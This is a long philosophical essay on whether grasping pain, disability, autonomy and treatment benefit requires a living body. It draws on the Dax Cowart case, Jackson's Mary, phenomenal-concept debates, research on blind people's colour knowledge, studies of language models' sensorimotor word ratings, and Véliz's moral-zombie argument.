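# Whether Understanding Pain, Disability, Autonomy and Treatment Benefit Requires a Living Body

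## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and biological research. People who practise it, whether on a hospital ethics committee or at a bedside, have to judge how bad a patient's pain is, how a disability affects a person's life, whether a refusal of treatment is really the patient's own decision, and whether a treatment is worth having. Until recently, everyone who made such judgments had a living body, so there was little practical reason to ask how much the judgments depended on having one. Now language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, also answer medical and moral questions.

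Some philosophers and roboticists hold that only a being that can be hurt, fall ill and die can understand pain, disability, autonomy or the benefit of a treatment. Others hold that a mind can learn these concepts from language, other people's reports and inference. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things, because "understand" can refer to several abilities and "body" to several kinds of thing.

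### The four principles

Probably the most popular framework in the field comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Beauchamp, a philosopher, leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, and Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, leaned towards rules of duty. While teaching together, they noticed that they could agree on a set of working principles without settling that disagreement, and the book grew out of those principles.

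Respect for autonomy means letting people decide about their own bodies and helping them do so by explaining the options and checking that they understand. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics*, a University of Washington teaching guide, describes a choice as autonomous when the patient acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. In practice, clinicians look for decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand the options, appreciate what they mean for one's own life, reason about them and express a choice. An adult with capacity may refuse even a life-saving blood transfusion, as Jehovah's Witnesses sometimes do.

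Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm, whether intentionally or through carelessness. Beneficence is the duty to do good, which includes preventing and removing harm. Pain falls under both, since much treatment causes pain and much of medicine exists to relieve it. Treatment benefit belongs mainly to beneficence, but assessing it requires counting the harms. In McCormick's example of an infected appendix, the surgeon should operate because surgery carries a small risk and a burst appendix carries a far larger one. Most hard cases are less clear because the benefits and harms are of different kinds. To weigh a longer life with paralysis against a shorter one without it, someone has to estimate how good life with paralysis is, which involves a view about disability.

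Justice is fairness in who gets care and who bears its costs. If a hospital ranks patients for a scarce treatment by expected quality of life, a low opinion of disabled lives becomes a reason to treat disabled people last. Beauchamp and Childress (2026) discuss quality of life under beneficence and unfair discrimination under justice in the ninth edition, so a mistake about disability can cause harm under both principles.

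None of the four principles outranks the others. Each binds *prima facie*, meaning it holds until a weightier moral consideration overrides it, and in a 2019 retrospective Beauchamp and Childress rejected the common reading that autonomy always takes priority. To reach a verdict from a principle, one has to specify it (say what it amounts to in this kind of case) and balance it against the rest. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, objects that neither step can work without a theory of what is good for people, which the framework lacks, because one cannot say what counts as a benefit or a harm without knowing what makes a life go well. If Shea is right, whoever applies the principles has to get that knowledge from somewhere else, perhaps from having lived in a body, or perhaps from asking the patient. McCormick makes the patient the only authority on whether living on in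 pain would be a greater harm than dying.

### Dax Cowart

Dax Cowart's case raises all four concepts, and bioethicists have argued about it for fifty years. On 25 July 1973 Cowart, a 25-year-old Air Force reservist, went with his father to look at some land in East Texas. Propane was leaking from a pipeline near their parked car, and it exploded when they tried to start the engine. Cowart asked the farmer who reached him for a gun to kill himself. His father died on the way to hospital. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) reports that the fire burned 65 percent of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and, according to his New York Times obituary, *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), every finger except part of his left thumb.

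Doctors at Parkland Hospital in Dallas treated Dax Cowart over his objections. *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (Parsi and Winslade, 2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. After eight months he moved to a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, where he soon refused to continue, and the doctor there accepted his refusal. His mother and his attorney then took him against his will to a burn unit in Galveston, where the painful procedures resumed. Gerrek and the Times both put the ordeal at fourteen months, though Gerrek divides it differently, into six months in hospital and eight in rehabilitation. The worst pain came when staff lowered him into a tank of bleach solution to disinfect the burns. Even after heavy doses of morphine, he said, it was "as if alcohol was being poured over raw flesh."

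Almost a year into Cowart's treatment, his doctors asked a psychiatrist, Robert White, to assess whether he was incompetent. A finding of incompetence would have let them treat him against his will. White and a second psychiatrist both found him competent, but the treatment continued with his mother's consent. Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of his care, did not believe Cowart really wanted to die when he said he did. The New York Times reports that Baxter compared him to a child who refuses an injection and then holds out his arm for it.

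After he went home, Cowart was depressed for years and twice tried to kill himself. His life later improved. He earned a law degree in 1986, won cases, married, and said he was happier than most people. But until his death in 2019 he maintained that forcing treatment on him had been wrong, and that if the same thing happened again, he would want to be free to refuse it and die.

In a public conversation with the law professor Robert Burt in 1996, published as *Confronting Death* (1998), Cowart said that pain had been his overriding reason for refusing treatment. The quality of the life ahead of him was "a distant second", and he admitted he had been wrong about that. A passage Burt read out from White's interview with Cowart in the hospital has a different emphasis. In it, Cowart called his blindness "one big factor" and allowed that he might feel differently if he could walk and do other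 things normally. Neither source is strong evidence, since the passage is one answer to one question and the later account is a memory more than twenty years old. The difference matters because other people could have corrected a mistaken forecast about life as a blind man, for example by introducing him to blind people, but nobody could have corrected him about how much the tank hurt.

A smaller episode supports Cowart's own account. He had refused surgery on his hands because earlier operations had been so painful. A medical student who visited every day asked him why, and whether guaranteed pain relief would change his mind. Cowart agreed to the operation once the director of the burn ward promised him as much medication as was safe, and the director kept his promise. Pain therefore seems to have been the reason for that refusal, at least.

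Not every burn survivor agrees with Cowart. Gerrek compares him with Andrea Rubin, who suffered burns to 58 percent of her body in 2014. While she was sedated, her friends begged the team to let her die, but her father consented to treatment. Rubin says she would have refused treatment, and that the team would have been wrong to listen. She doubts that people with injuries like hers and Cowart's have decision-making capacity in the early stages. Parsi and Winslade answer that four decades of medical progress separate the two patients, and that Rubin's doctors managed her pain well. Only survivors can give this sort of testimony. Rubin's doubts are also about the first weeks, but White examined Cowart most of a year after his injury.

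### What it means to grasp a concept

In the conversation with Burt, Cowart quoted a line of Keats, "Until we are sick, we understand not", and agreed with it. But he added that even he, a former burn patient, could no longer fully appreciate what a patient on a burn ward goes through, because the mind blocks out much of the pain. This complicates the line, because he had lost some kind of understanding despite having been sick, yet he could still explain burn treatment, argue about it, and say what ought to change. "Understanding" has at least four different meanings here.

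*Concept possession* is being able to use a concept correctly in classifying, inferring and explaining. Someone has the concept of pain in this sense if they know that burns hurt, that morphine dulls pain, and that a patient may refuse an operation because they dread the pain. *Experiential knowledge* is knowing what a state is like from having been in it, which Cowart felt he was losing. *Reliable application* is reaching sound judgments with the concept across varied and unfamiliar cases, not only textbook ones. *Moral concern* is being moved by what the concept picks out, such as another person's pain, rather than only recognising it.

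In the events of 1973 and 1974, people had some of these without the others. Baxter and White both had the concept of autonomy, but they applied it to the same patient with opposite results. Cowart accepted that his doctors honestly thought they were acting in his interest, so by his account they were concerned for him but judged wrongly. He had no experience of living with a disability when he predicted that such a life would not be worth having. He thought the nurses understood patients better than most of the physicians did, partly because they were in the room hour after hour, and he did not suggest that they had been burned themselves.

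### Which body, and how much it has to do

"Body" also needs to be divided into separate senses. *Physical embodiment* is having sensors and moving parts in the world. *Vulnerable embodiment* is having a body that must keep itself going and can fail, whether or not it is alive. *Biological embodiment* is being a living organism, with metabolism, growth, illness and death. A human being has all three. A warehouse robot has only the first, because it does nothing to keep itself going and someone else replaces its battery. An engineer could in principle build something that had vulnerable embodiment but was not alive. *Sentience*, a separate concept, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and whether it depends on having a body is disputed.

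The statement that understanding requires a body could be any of twelve claims, given four senses of grasping and three kinds of body, or forty-eight if pain, disability, autonomy and treatment benefit are taken separately. Some of these claims may be true and others false. Even if nobody can know what a burn feels like without a living body, someone without one might still be able to tell when a patient is getting too little morphine. The best-known positions in the debate also make different claims. The philosopher Carissa Véliz's claim that understanding pain requires having felt it is about experience, and it implies the need for a body only if experience requires one. The claim that ethics needs a mortal body is mostly about moral concern.

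"Requires" is also a strong word, because it claims that a living body is necessary. A necessary condition is one that must be met, while a sufficient condition is enough by itself. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for fire but not sufficient. The surgeons, psychiatrists, mother and lawyer who dealt with Cowart all had living bodies, yet they disagreed about whether he could decide for himself, so some of them must have been wrong. A living body is therefore not sufficient for applying these concepts reliably, though it may still be necessary. A single agent that applied them reliably without a living body would refute the claim that one is necessary.

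### Five agents

So it helps to have some candidates, chosen because each lacks something different.

| Agent | Physical body | Vulnerable body | Living body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who has never been seriously ill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experience of grave illness |
| Person born unable to feel pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experience of physical pain |
| Language model | No | No | No | Any body of its own |
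| Robot that only navigates | Yes | No | No | Any stake in its own survival |
| Robot that registers damage to itself | Yes | In part | No | Life, and perhaps feeling |

Medicine already relies on doctors to judge what cancer or paralysis means to a patient, even when they have had nothing worse than toothache or influenza themselves. Anyone who argues that machines can't make such judgments because they lack experience therefore has to explain why doctors can.

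Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare condition in which a person is born largely or wholly unable to feel physical pain. People with the condition can still break bones, fall ill, grieve and die. Their cases help separate the role of having a living body from the role of having felt physical pain, since the two nearly always occur together. If they judge other people's pain well, then applying the concept of pain reliably does not require having felt physical pain, though their other suffering may help them.

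A language model that isn't connected to a robot has only words. The hardware that runs it can break, but the model has no sensors or limbs and does nothing to keep the computers running. The navigating robot is nearly the opposite. A hospital delivery cart that maps the corridors and steers round the beds, for example, has a body and a place in the world but doesn't understand what the beds are for. The last robot detects damage to its own parts and changes its behaviour to protect them. The table lists its body as vulnerable only "in part" because the robot guards against damage but doesn't have to keep itself going.

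A robot that registers damage when its arm bends the wrong way may not be in pain, and philosophers and scientists dispute whether any present AI system has experiences at all. Much of the question can be studied without settling that dispute. Concept possession and reliable application show up in performance, so researchers can put cases to a system and compare its judgments with those of patients and experienced clinicians. They can suppose, for argument's sake, that the system feels nothing, and ask how much it can still do. If it turned out to feel something, its successes would no longer count against the view that understanding needs experience, but they would still count against the view that understanding needs a living body. Experiential knowledge does depend on the answer, since a system without experiences lacks it by definition. Moral concern is harder to place, because people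 disagree about whether being moved by someone's pain has to be a feeling or can consist in what one notices, gives weight to and does.

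## Having a concept without the experience behind it

John Locke wrote in 1690 that nobody could "frame the idea of a scent he had never smelt", and David Hume wrote in 1748 that a blind man can form no notion of colours. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, quotes both as forerunners of the view that some concepts require experience, which was still orthodox among philosophers of mind when he wrote. If that view is right about pain, then a person born unable to feel pain lacks at least one concept of pain that other people have, and so does a language model that feels nothing.

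Most of the argument since then has been about colour, which is convenient because psychologists can ask people blind from birth what they know about it.

### Mary and the bat

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known modern version of the argument in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she finally leaves and sees something red, Jackson argued, she learns what it is like to see red. Ball sets out the reasoning in steps:

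1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she could not have before her release.
3. So there are facts about human colour vision that she could not know before her release.
4. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Jackson used Mary's case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Bioethicists don't need to settle that dispute. They need only consider the claim that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and how much that would show. Before she leaves, she can already say which things are red, why they look red to people, and who will have trouble telling red from green. She gains experiential knowledge by leaving, but nothing in the story implies that she made mistakes about colour before. By the same reasoning, a person born unable to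 feel pain and a language model without experiences don't know what pain is like, but either might still judge correctly which patients are in pain.

Unlike any real person or model, Mary knows every physical fact. Anyone who has had a bad burn learned a lot from it without trying, for example that it goes on hurting long after the skin has cooled. Mary could work that out from her science, but a real person who has never felt pain has to hear it from somebody, and may not think to ask.

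Thomas Nagel had made a related point in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Many bats find their way by sending out high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. Nagel thought humans could not imagine what it is like to be a bat, because human imagination has only human experience to work with. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that only gives an idea of what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

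Nagel thought that one person can take up another's point of view if the two are enough alike, and that this gets harder the more they differ. Someone born without pain is still much like other people, and can usually build on their experience of pressure, tiredness and fear to understand it. A language model without experiences has nothing similar to build on. But Nagel thought description could be of some use even when the difference is large. He suggested that people might develop concepts for explaining to someone blind from birth what seeing is like, and he expected the structure of an experience to be easier to convey than the rest of it.

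### Concepts that only the experienced can have

Many philosophers explain Mary's discovery by saying that she acquires a new *phenomenal concept*, which they define as a concept of an experience that a human being can normally possess only after having had that experience. Odd exceptions are possible, such as if a surgeon implanted the concept directly in someone's brain.

The theory is popular partly because it lets physicalists accept that Mary learns something. Someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer can still form the new belief that Samuel Clemens was a writer, even though this is the same fact, since Twain was Clemens. Similarly, Mary already knew in her room that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red. Once outside, she can think about that fact with a new concept, so explaining what she learns doesn't require any facts beyond the physical ones.

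On one account, a phenomenal concept is an ability to recognise a kind of experience when it recurs. On another, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, thinking with the concept involves a sample of the experience itself, a little like quoting a word by producing it. On either account, someone who has never had the experience cannot think with the concept, because they have nothing to recognise and no sample to use.

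The theory implies that a person born unable to feel pain and a language model without experiences both lack the phenomenal concept of pain. It allows that both could still have an ordinary concept of it. Physicalists who hold the theory also describe an ordinary, non-phenomenal concept of red that picks out the same thing as the phenomenal one, and Mary has that concept in her room. The theory leaves open how much a person could do at a bedside with only the ordinary concept of pain.

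### Arthritis in the thigh

Ball denies that there are any phenomenal concepts. He starts from a case the philosopher Tyler Burge published in 1979. A patient who has arthritis in his ankles comes to believe that he has it in his thigh as well. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge argued that the patient still has the concept of arthritis but has a false belief about it.

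Ball, following Burge, finds it hard to believe that the patient really has a private concept, *tharthritis*, which covers joints and thighs alike. If he did, he and the doctor wouldn't agree about anything when they both say there is arthritis in his ankles. And if he had been thinking about tharthritis all along, he ought to protest that the doctor is quibbling over words, but he would actually accept that he was mistaken about his thigh. Even if he did have the private concept, he could have the ordinary one too.

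The patient's concept is still the concept of arthritis, despite his mistake, because he lets other speakers settle what the word covers. This is *deference*, the very common practice of using a concept one only partly understands by relying on others who understand it better. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm, yet he could still believe that there were elms in the park.

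Ball then argues that concepts of experience work in the same way. People can express them in ordinary language, and can have them while being wrong about them. Many people think that nausea is a kind of pain, for instance, but would accept correction. So Mary can pick up these concepts in her room by talking to people who see colours. After her release, she could truly say that she used to wonder what it's like to see red but now she knows. This supports Ball's view because it makes sense only if she was wondering about the same thing before. A further reason is that if her concept of red were entirely new, she would also be learning that what it's like to see red is not a number, which she surely knew already.

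Ball briefly extends the argument to pain. Block had used the letter Q to name what a particular pain of his felt like, and he meant it to express a phenomenal concept. Ball imagines "Pain-Mary", who has never felt pain but could come to believe that Q is painful and defer to Block about what Q is. In most cases, people would count that as having the concept. She might not even need anyone to defer to, since a scientist working alone could find that some brain state goes with an experience and decide to use a word for whatever being in that state is like.

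*Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, by Alter, argues that the argument about Mary still works with modest changes even if Ball is right about deference. Alter appeals to conceptual mastery, a fuller grasp than merely having a concept. Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that this appeal fails.

For bioethics, mastering a concept matters more than merely having it. Ball counts a person as having a concept if they can think with it at all, even if most of their beliefs about it are false, which takes less than being able to use it correctly. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis in this sense, but he doesn't understand it well enough to diagnose the disease. Ball also grants that Mary's conception of red is impoverished while she is in her room, because she has no images or memories of red. Deference to other speakers therefore ensures only that a person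 born without pain is talking about pain when they say "pain", and that others can correct them, while how well they judge depends on how much they have gone on to learn.

Burge and Ball start from people who plainly have beliefs and who mean to use a word as others do, so applying the argument to a language model requires the extra premise that the model has beliefs and intentions too. A model has learned its use of "pain" from the writing of millions of people, and it will often revise an answer when someone corrects it. This looks like deference, but whether it is depends on that premise, which neither philosopher's argument settles. If the premise is true, never having felt pain is no further obstacle to the model's having the concept in Ball's sense.

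### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how anyone learns the word "pain". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, things that keep changing, or nothing. If people can still use the word with one another, its meaning can't come from whatever is in the box.

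Wittgenstein thought the same would be true of "pain" if pain were a private object that each person named by looking inward. He didn't deny that people have pains, but he rejected this account of how the word gets its meaning. In the account he offered instead, a child gets hurt and cries, and adults teach the child to say "ow" and later "my knee hurts". The words replace the crying. Adults can teach these words because they can see the grazed knee and hear the child.

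On this view, a person born without pain can learn much of what there is to learn about the word "pain". They can learn when to say that someone else is in pain, when to suspect pretence, and what people do to help. But they can't learn to say "I'm in pain" in the usual way, because they have no cries of pain for the words to replace. Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word, and then asks how anyone would find out.

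A language model has less to go on. It was trained on more descriptions of people wincing than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it doesn't wince, and a model trained only on text has never seen anyone do so. Wittgenstein also held that one can ascribe sensations only to a living human being or to something that behaves like one. That bears on whether a model could be in pain, but a model might recognise a patient's pain without having any of its own. His account is therefore fairly favourable to a model's claim that someone else is in pain, but doesn't support a model's claim to be in pain itself.

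Even if public signs are enough to teach people what "pain" means, this account of the word may leave out what a patient cares about most. Two patients with the same burns and the same grimace may be suffering to very different degrees, and a treatment decision can depend on the difference.

### What blind people know about colour

These theories rely on intuitions about what a person without the experience would fail to grasp. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University have tested these intuitions for colour. In a National Eye Institute summary of their work (2021), Bedny describes the usual assumption, which goes back to Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

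In an abstract, Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues ask whether blind people learn only shallow verbal associations, such as "banana" with "yellow", or something they can reason with. They had 20 blind and 20 sighted adults report the colours of natural kinds, such as bananas, and of artifacts. The research group's published study also asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. The blind adults were less likely than the sighted ones to answer "yellow" for bananas or "red" for stop signs, but both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars might well differ. This is what one would expect of people who know why things have the colours they do. A banana's colour comes from the kind of fruit it is, and a stop sign's colour serves its function, while a car can be whatever colour the buyer likes.

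Blind participants could also do this for objects that were new to them. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they relied on the object's category and reached much the same conclusions as sighted people. They can't have been repeating phrases they had heard, because nobody had told them anything about these objects. Barratt thinks the knowledge almost certainly came from language. The blind adults knew fewer of the arbitrary facts but understood just as well as sighted people, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected. With only twenty people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in understanding.

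According to a 2023 *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. Apparently people learn some of this association through language, and sight strengthens it.

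Blind and sighted people differ more when they have to compare or sort things. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reviews a study in which both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be bigger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups.

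So people who have never seen colour can have the concept of it, in the sense that they can use it to classify, infer and explain. A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that the blind participants were using only the ordinary concept of colour. Even if so, the ordinary concept is enough for people to reason about objects they have never come across.

### Language models and words for the body

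Blind people still have living bodies and four other senses, and they can learn a good deal about shape and size by touch. A language model has much less to draw on. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used models to test how much of a word's meaning can be learned from language alone.

Xu and colleagues used about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on nine features, of which the researchers used seven, including valence (how good or bad the thing is), how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how far they experience each thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini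 1.0, with one change. Asking how far the model itself experienced things through the senses or movement kept producing the reply that it had no biological body, so they asked about human beings instead.

GPT-4's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models did worse on the senses and worst on movement. The researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons covering the four models and seven non-bodily features, they found no sign that the model fell short. This was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

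That is the study's main result, but the models differed a lot. GPT-4 had all six of the successes on senses and movement. The sense closest to pain is interoception, the perception of what is going on inside one's own body. GPT-4 fell short of human agreement on interoception by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, while Gemini 1.0 fell short by about four standard deviations. It is hard to argue from this that language cannot convey how people associate words with inner sensations, because one of the four models had very nearly matched human agreement in 2023.

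Training on images as well as text may have helped GPT-4. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on features connected with vision, and how strongly a feature was connected with vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains. When Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. But the companies disclose little about training, and GPT-4 surely differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too.

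*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". Each model was asked to list whatever properties or situations came to mind, rather than give ratings, and the kinds of answers were compared with people's. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and training on images didn't close the gap.

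When the researchers asked the same models to rate words on emotion, touch, morality and other features, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. So the models contain a good deal of information about a word's emotional and bodily associations, but their answers tend to leave it out unless the prompt asks for it. This is somewhat like the blind participants who knew the colours of vegetables but didn't sort by them. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) also supports this, with evidence that sensory cues in a prompt can shift a text-only model's internal representations towards those of models trained on sensory data.

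This could matter at a bedside. A patient who asks about an operation may not mention being frightened, but a good doctor considers it anyway. Still, listing associations for single words is very different from answering a frightened patient, whose words would supply plenty of cues.

People can also teach a model what it lacks without giving it a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings of how they experience things through the senses and the body. They compared which English words the model and people treated as alike, and found that the training raised the match from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words. Training on questions and answers instead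 of ratings helped much less, however, and part of what the model learned may simply have been how people fill in rating scales.

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), Milano and Nolfi used 10,000 demonstrations to train a simulated agent to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. The agent's representations of the instructions came only from learning to act on them, yet they lined up well with those of several language models, scoring 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match.

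That result is striking for balls, boxes and keys, but it shows little about pain. All 108 instructions combine one of six phrases for an action with one of three objects and one of six colours, which left little room for disagreement about structure. One of the phrases was "escape from", and the agent learned to move away from the blue box because the demonstrator had done so. The box could not hurt it. An agent like this has experience of acting, in a thin sense, but no body that can be harmed.

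### Moral words and the case for grounding

If language can convey so much about colour, it might convey moral concepts even better, since people teach and dispute those largely in words. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that it does. They hold that a value such as fairness consists of its relations to other things. A child learns it by connecting, for example, effort with reward and complaints with broken rules. A society's writing records an enormous number of these connections, and a model trained on that writing learns them. They even think that lacking a body is "almost required" for representing everybody's point of view, because a body ties a person to one.

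Their argument depends heavily on their account of meaning, in which a sign has meaning if it picks out something else for an agent, and one word leading a model to another word counts. Anyone who thinks meaning takes more than this will not accept that the model grasps anything. They also concede that a model will miss traditions that people pass on by word of mouth, and they restrict the claim to concepts whose truth people settle in language, with gender as their clearest example. Autonomy may well be such a concept, at least in part, because people argue over what counts as a free choice and write down the results. Pain fits much less well, because people don't settle whether a burn hurts by discussing it.

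*Grounded cognition* is the main opposing theory. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, its best-known defender, holds that people think partly with the systems they use to perceive, act and feel. When they think about a hammer, they partly re-enact seeing and swinging one. In *Grounding Intelligence*, Abbate and Gaudenzi summarise the theory as the view that cognition depends jointly on the senses (including inner ones such as emotion and reward), the body, and the physical and social surroundings. They accept that language models are intelligent, but call this "ungrounded intelligence" and say that it comes without motives of its own.

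A defender of grounding can accept that a model has learned the connections between moral words, but reply that these connections are only left over from people's experiences. On this view, people wrote about unfairness because somebody had cheated them and it hurt. The 2026 finding that models answer with words where people answer with feelings fits this reply well, as does some evidence from brain injury. Xu and colleagues note that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process words for actions.

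But this evidence is about how human beings acquire their concepts, and the question is whether any thinker must acquire them in the same way. In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) argues that much writing on embodiment confuses the two. A body may enable people to think about the world without limiting what every possible mind can think. His favourite example is a theorem which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing. Nobody could picture how at first, but several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually found a way by working together. They were all thinking about the same sphere, even though they had different senses to draw on.

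Mathematics is the easiest case for Wolfendale, since nobody supposes that a sphere feels like anything. The colour studies support him in a harder case. Blind people can reason about colour, which they could not do if having a concept always required re-enacting the relevant perception. The theory could be weakened to let other experiences stand in for the missing one, and that is plausible for human beings. But it would then be much less useful for denying that a person born without pain can understand it, since that person has plenty of other experiences to draw on.

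### How far colour is a guide to pain

Someone who has never felt pain seems able to learn to classify it, make inferences about it and explain it at least as well as a blind person can with colour. Pain may well be easier to learn about, because a person who has never felt it can still see the injury, hear the groan and watch the patient guard the sore arm, whereas touching a banana gives a blind person no hint of its colour.

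Unlike red, however, pain feels bad. Someone who has had a severe burn knows what it is to want something to stop more than anything else. This badness is not quite the same as the sensation, since some patients on morphine report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. The badness is also the part of pain that matters most for nonmaleficence and beneficence. A doctor who could describe the location, type and duration of every pain, but had no idea what was so terrible about it, would be missing the reason to treat it. The colour studies don't test whether a person could learn from description what is so terrible about pain.

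People born without physical pain may have more experience to help them understand it than people born blind have for colour. Someone blind from birth has never seen any colour from which to imagine another. Most people who have never felt pain have been frightened or miserable and wanted the feeling to end, so they know what it is like to feel bad, but need other people to tell them how pain compares.

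A language model that feels nothing is in a different position, because it has to learn even what badness is from words. It does learn something, since valence was among the features on which GPT-4 agreed best with people. But everyone agrees that pain is bad, so a model can rate the word correctly without being able to judge a case. Dax Cowart and his doctors all knew that pain was bad, but they disagreed about whether the burn treatment was worth it to him when the alternative was death. Ratings of single words don't measure that kind of judgment.

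Pain also differs from colour in who can correct a mistake. Any sighted person can tell a blind man that he has picked out the wrong tie. Nobody else can observe a patient's pain, so the patient is usually the one to defer to. This applies equally to doctors who have felt pain, though they might find it harder to defer. A doctor who has broken a wrist, for example, might compare the patient's pain with their own.

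## The argument that understanding pain requires having felt it

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that understanding what it means to hurt somebody requires experiential knowledge of pain, and that learning facts, such as that burns are agonising, is not enough. Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was asking who should answer for the harm caused by algorithms used to help decide whom to hire, sack or jail. She concluded that it can't be the algorithms, because they aren't *moral agents*. Moral agents, such as most adults, can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame for what they do. Babies and hurricanes are not moral agents.

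Her argument has two main premises, one about understanding and one about pain, and the rest follows quickly:

1. A moral agent must understand what it means to inflict pain on someone.
2. Understanding this requires experiential knowledge of pain.
3. Only a sentient being can have experiential knowledge of pain.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

For Véliz, the pain premise in the second line requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour and want to help her, although someone who has given birth is closer to knowing what she feels. A doctor who has never had anything worse than toothache therefore easily meets the requirement.

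The five lines do not mention a living body. Véliz says only that it "might be" that nothing without a biological body can be sentient, and she ends by allowing that sentience may need "some kind of embodiment". Her evidence is that human feelings involve racing hearts, sweat and goose bumps, and she thinks this puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that algorithms feel. If engineers built a machine that felt pleasure and pain, her argument would give no reason to deny that it could be a moral agent.

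### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences. Véliz adapts this idea to describe a *moral zombie*, which does everything a human moral agent does, such as giving to charity, protecting people, insulting them and betraying them, but never feels pain, pleasure, guilt or sympathy. She accepts that one can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, since even a hurricane can do harm, but she thinks the idea that it could be a moral agent is incoherent.

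If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop treading on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off, Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks the same of a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and so treats the shopper's tiredness as an instruction rather than a reason. An unfeeling machine's "values" could be no more than items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

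The zombie example is persuasive, but it can't show that a being without feelings would judge patients badly, because the zombie by definition judges them as well as people do. It steps off someone's foot whenever a decent person would, gives morphine whenever a good doctor would, and asks the patient the same questions first. It therefore applies the concept of pain as reliably as people do, whatever else it may lack.

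Véliz argues separately that real algorithms would make bad moral judgments. This is her reply to functionalists, who think that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She doubts that anyone will build a machine that fully matches human moral judgment, because nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules. A programmer might design a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still go wrong in other cases nobody had foreseen.

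This was a fair worry about programs built from explicit rules. A language model instead learns from an enormous number of examples, and it doesn't need a special exception to handle a child who cries when vaccinated. It may still fail in unfamiliar cases, but researchers can test for that. The difficulty of writing a complete list of rules also has little to do with pain, since a programmer who had felt plenty of pain still couldn't write one.

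Her other answer to the functionalists, which she cares about more, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design, buy and run them escape responsibility. Locking a robot in a cell would only be a show of punishment, since the robot doesn't value freedom. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a hospital to hold people responsible for its software. But her argument is about the effects of calling machines moral agents, and those effects could be just as bad if the machines understood pain perfectly.

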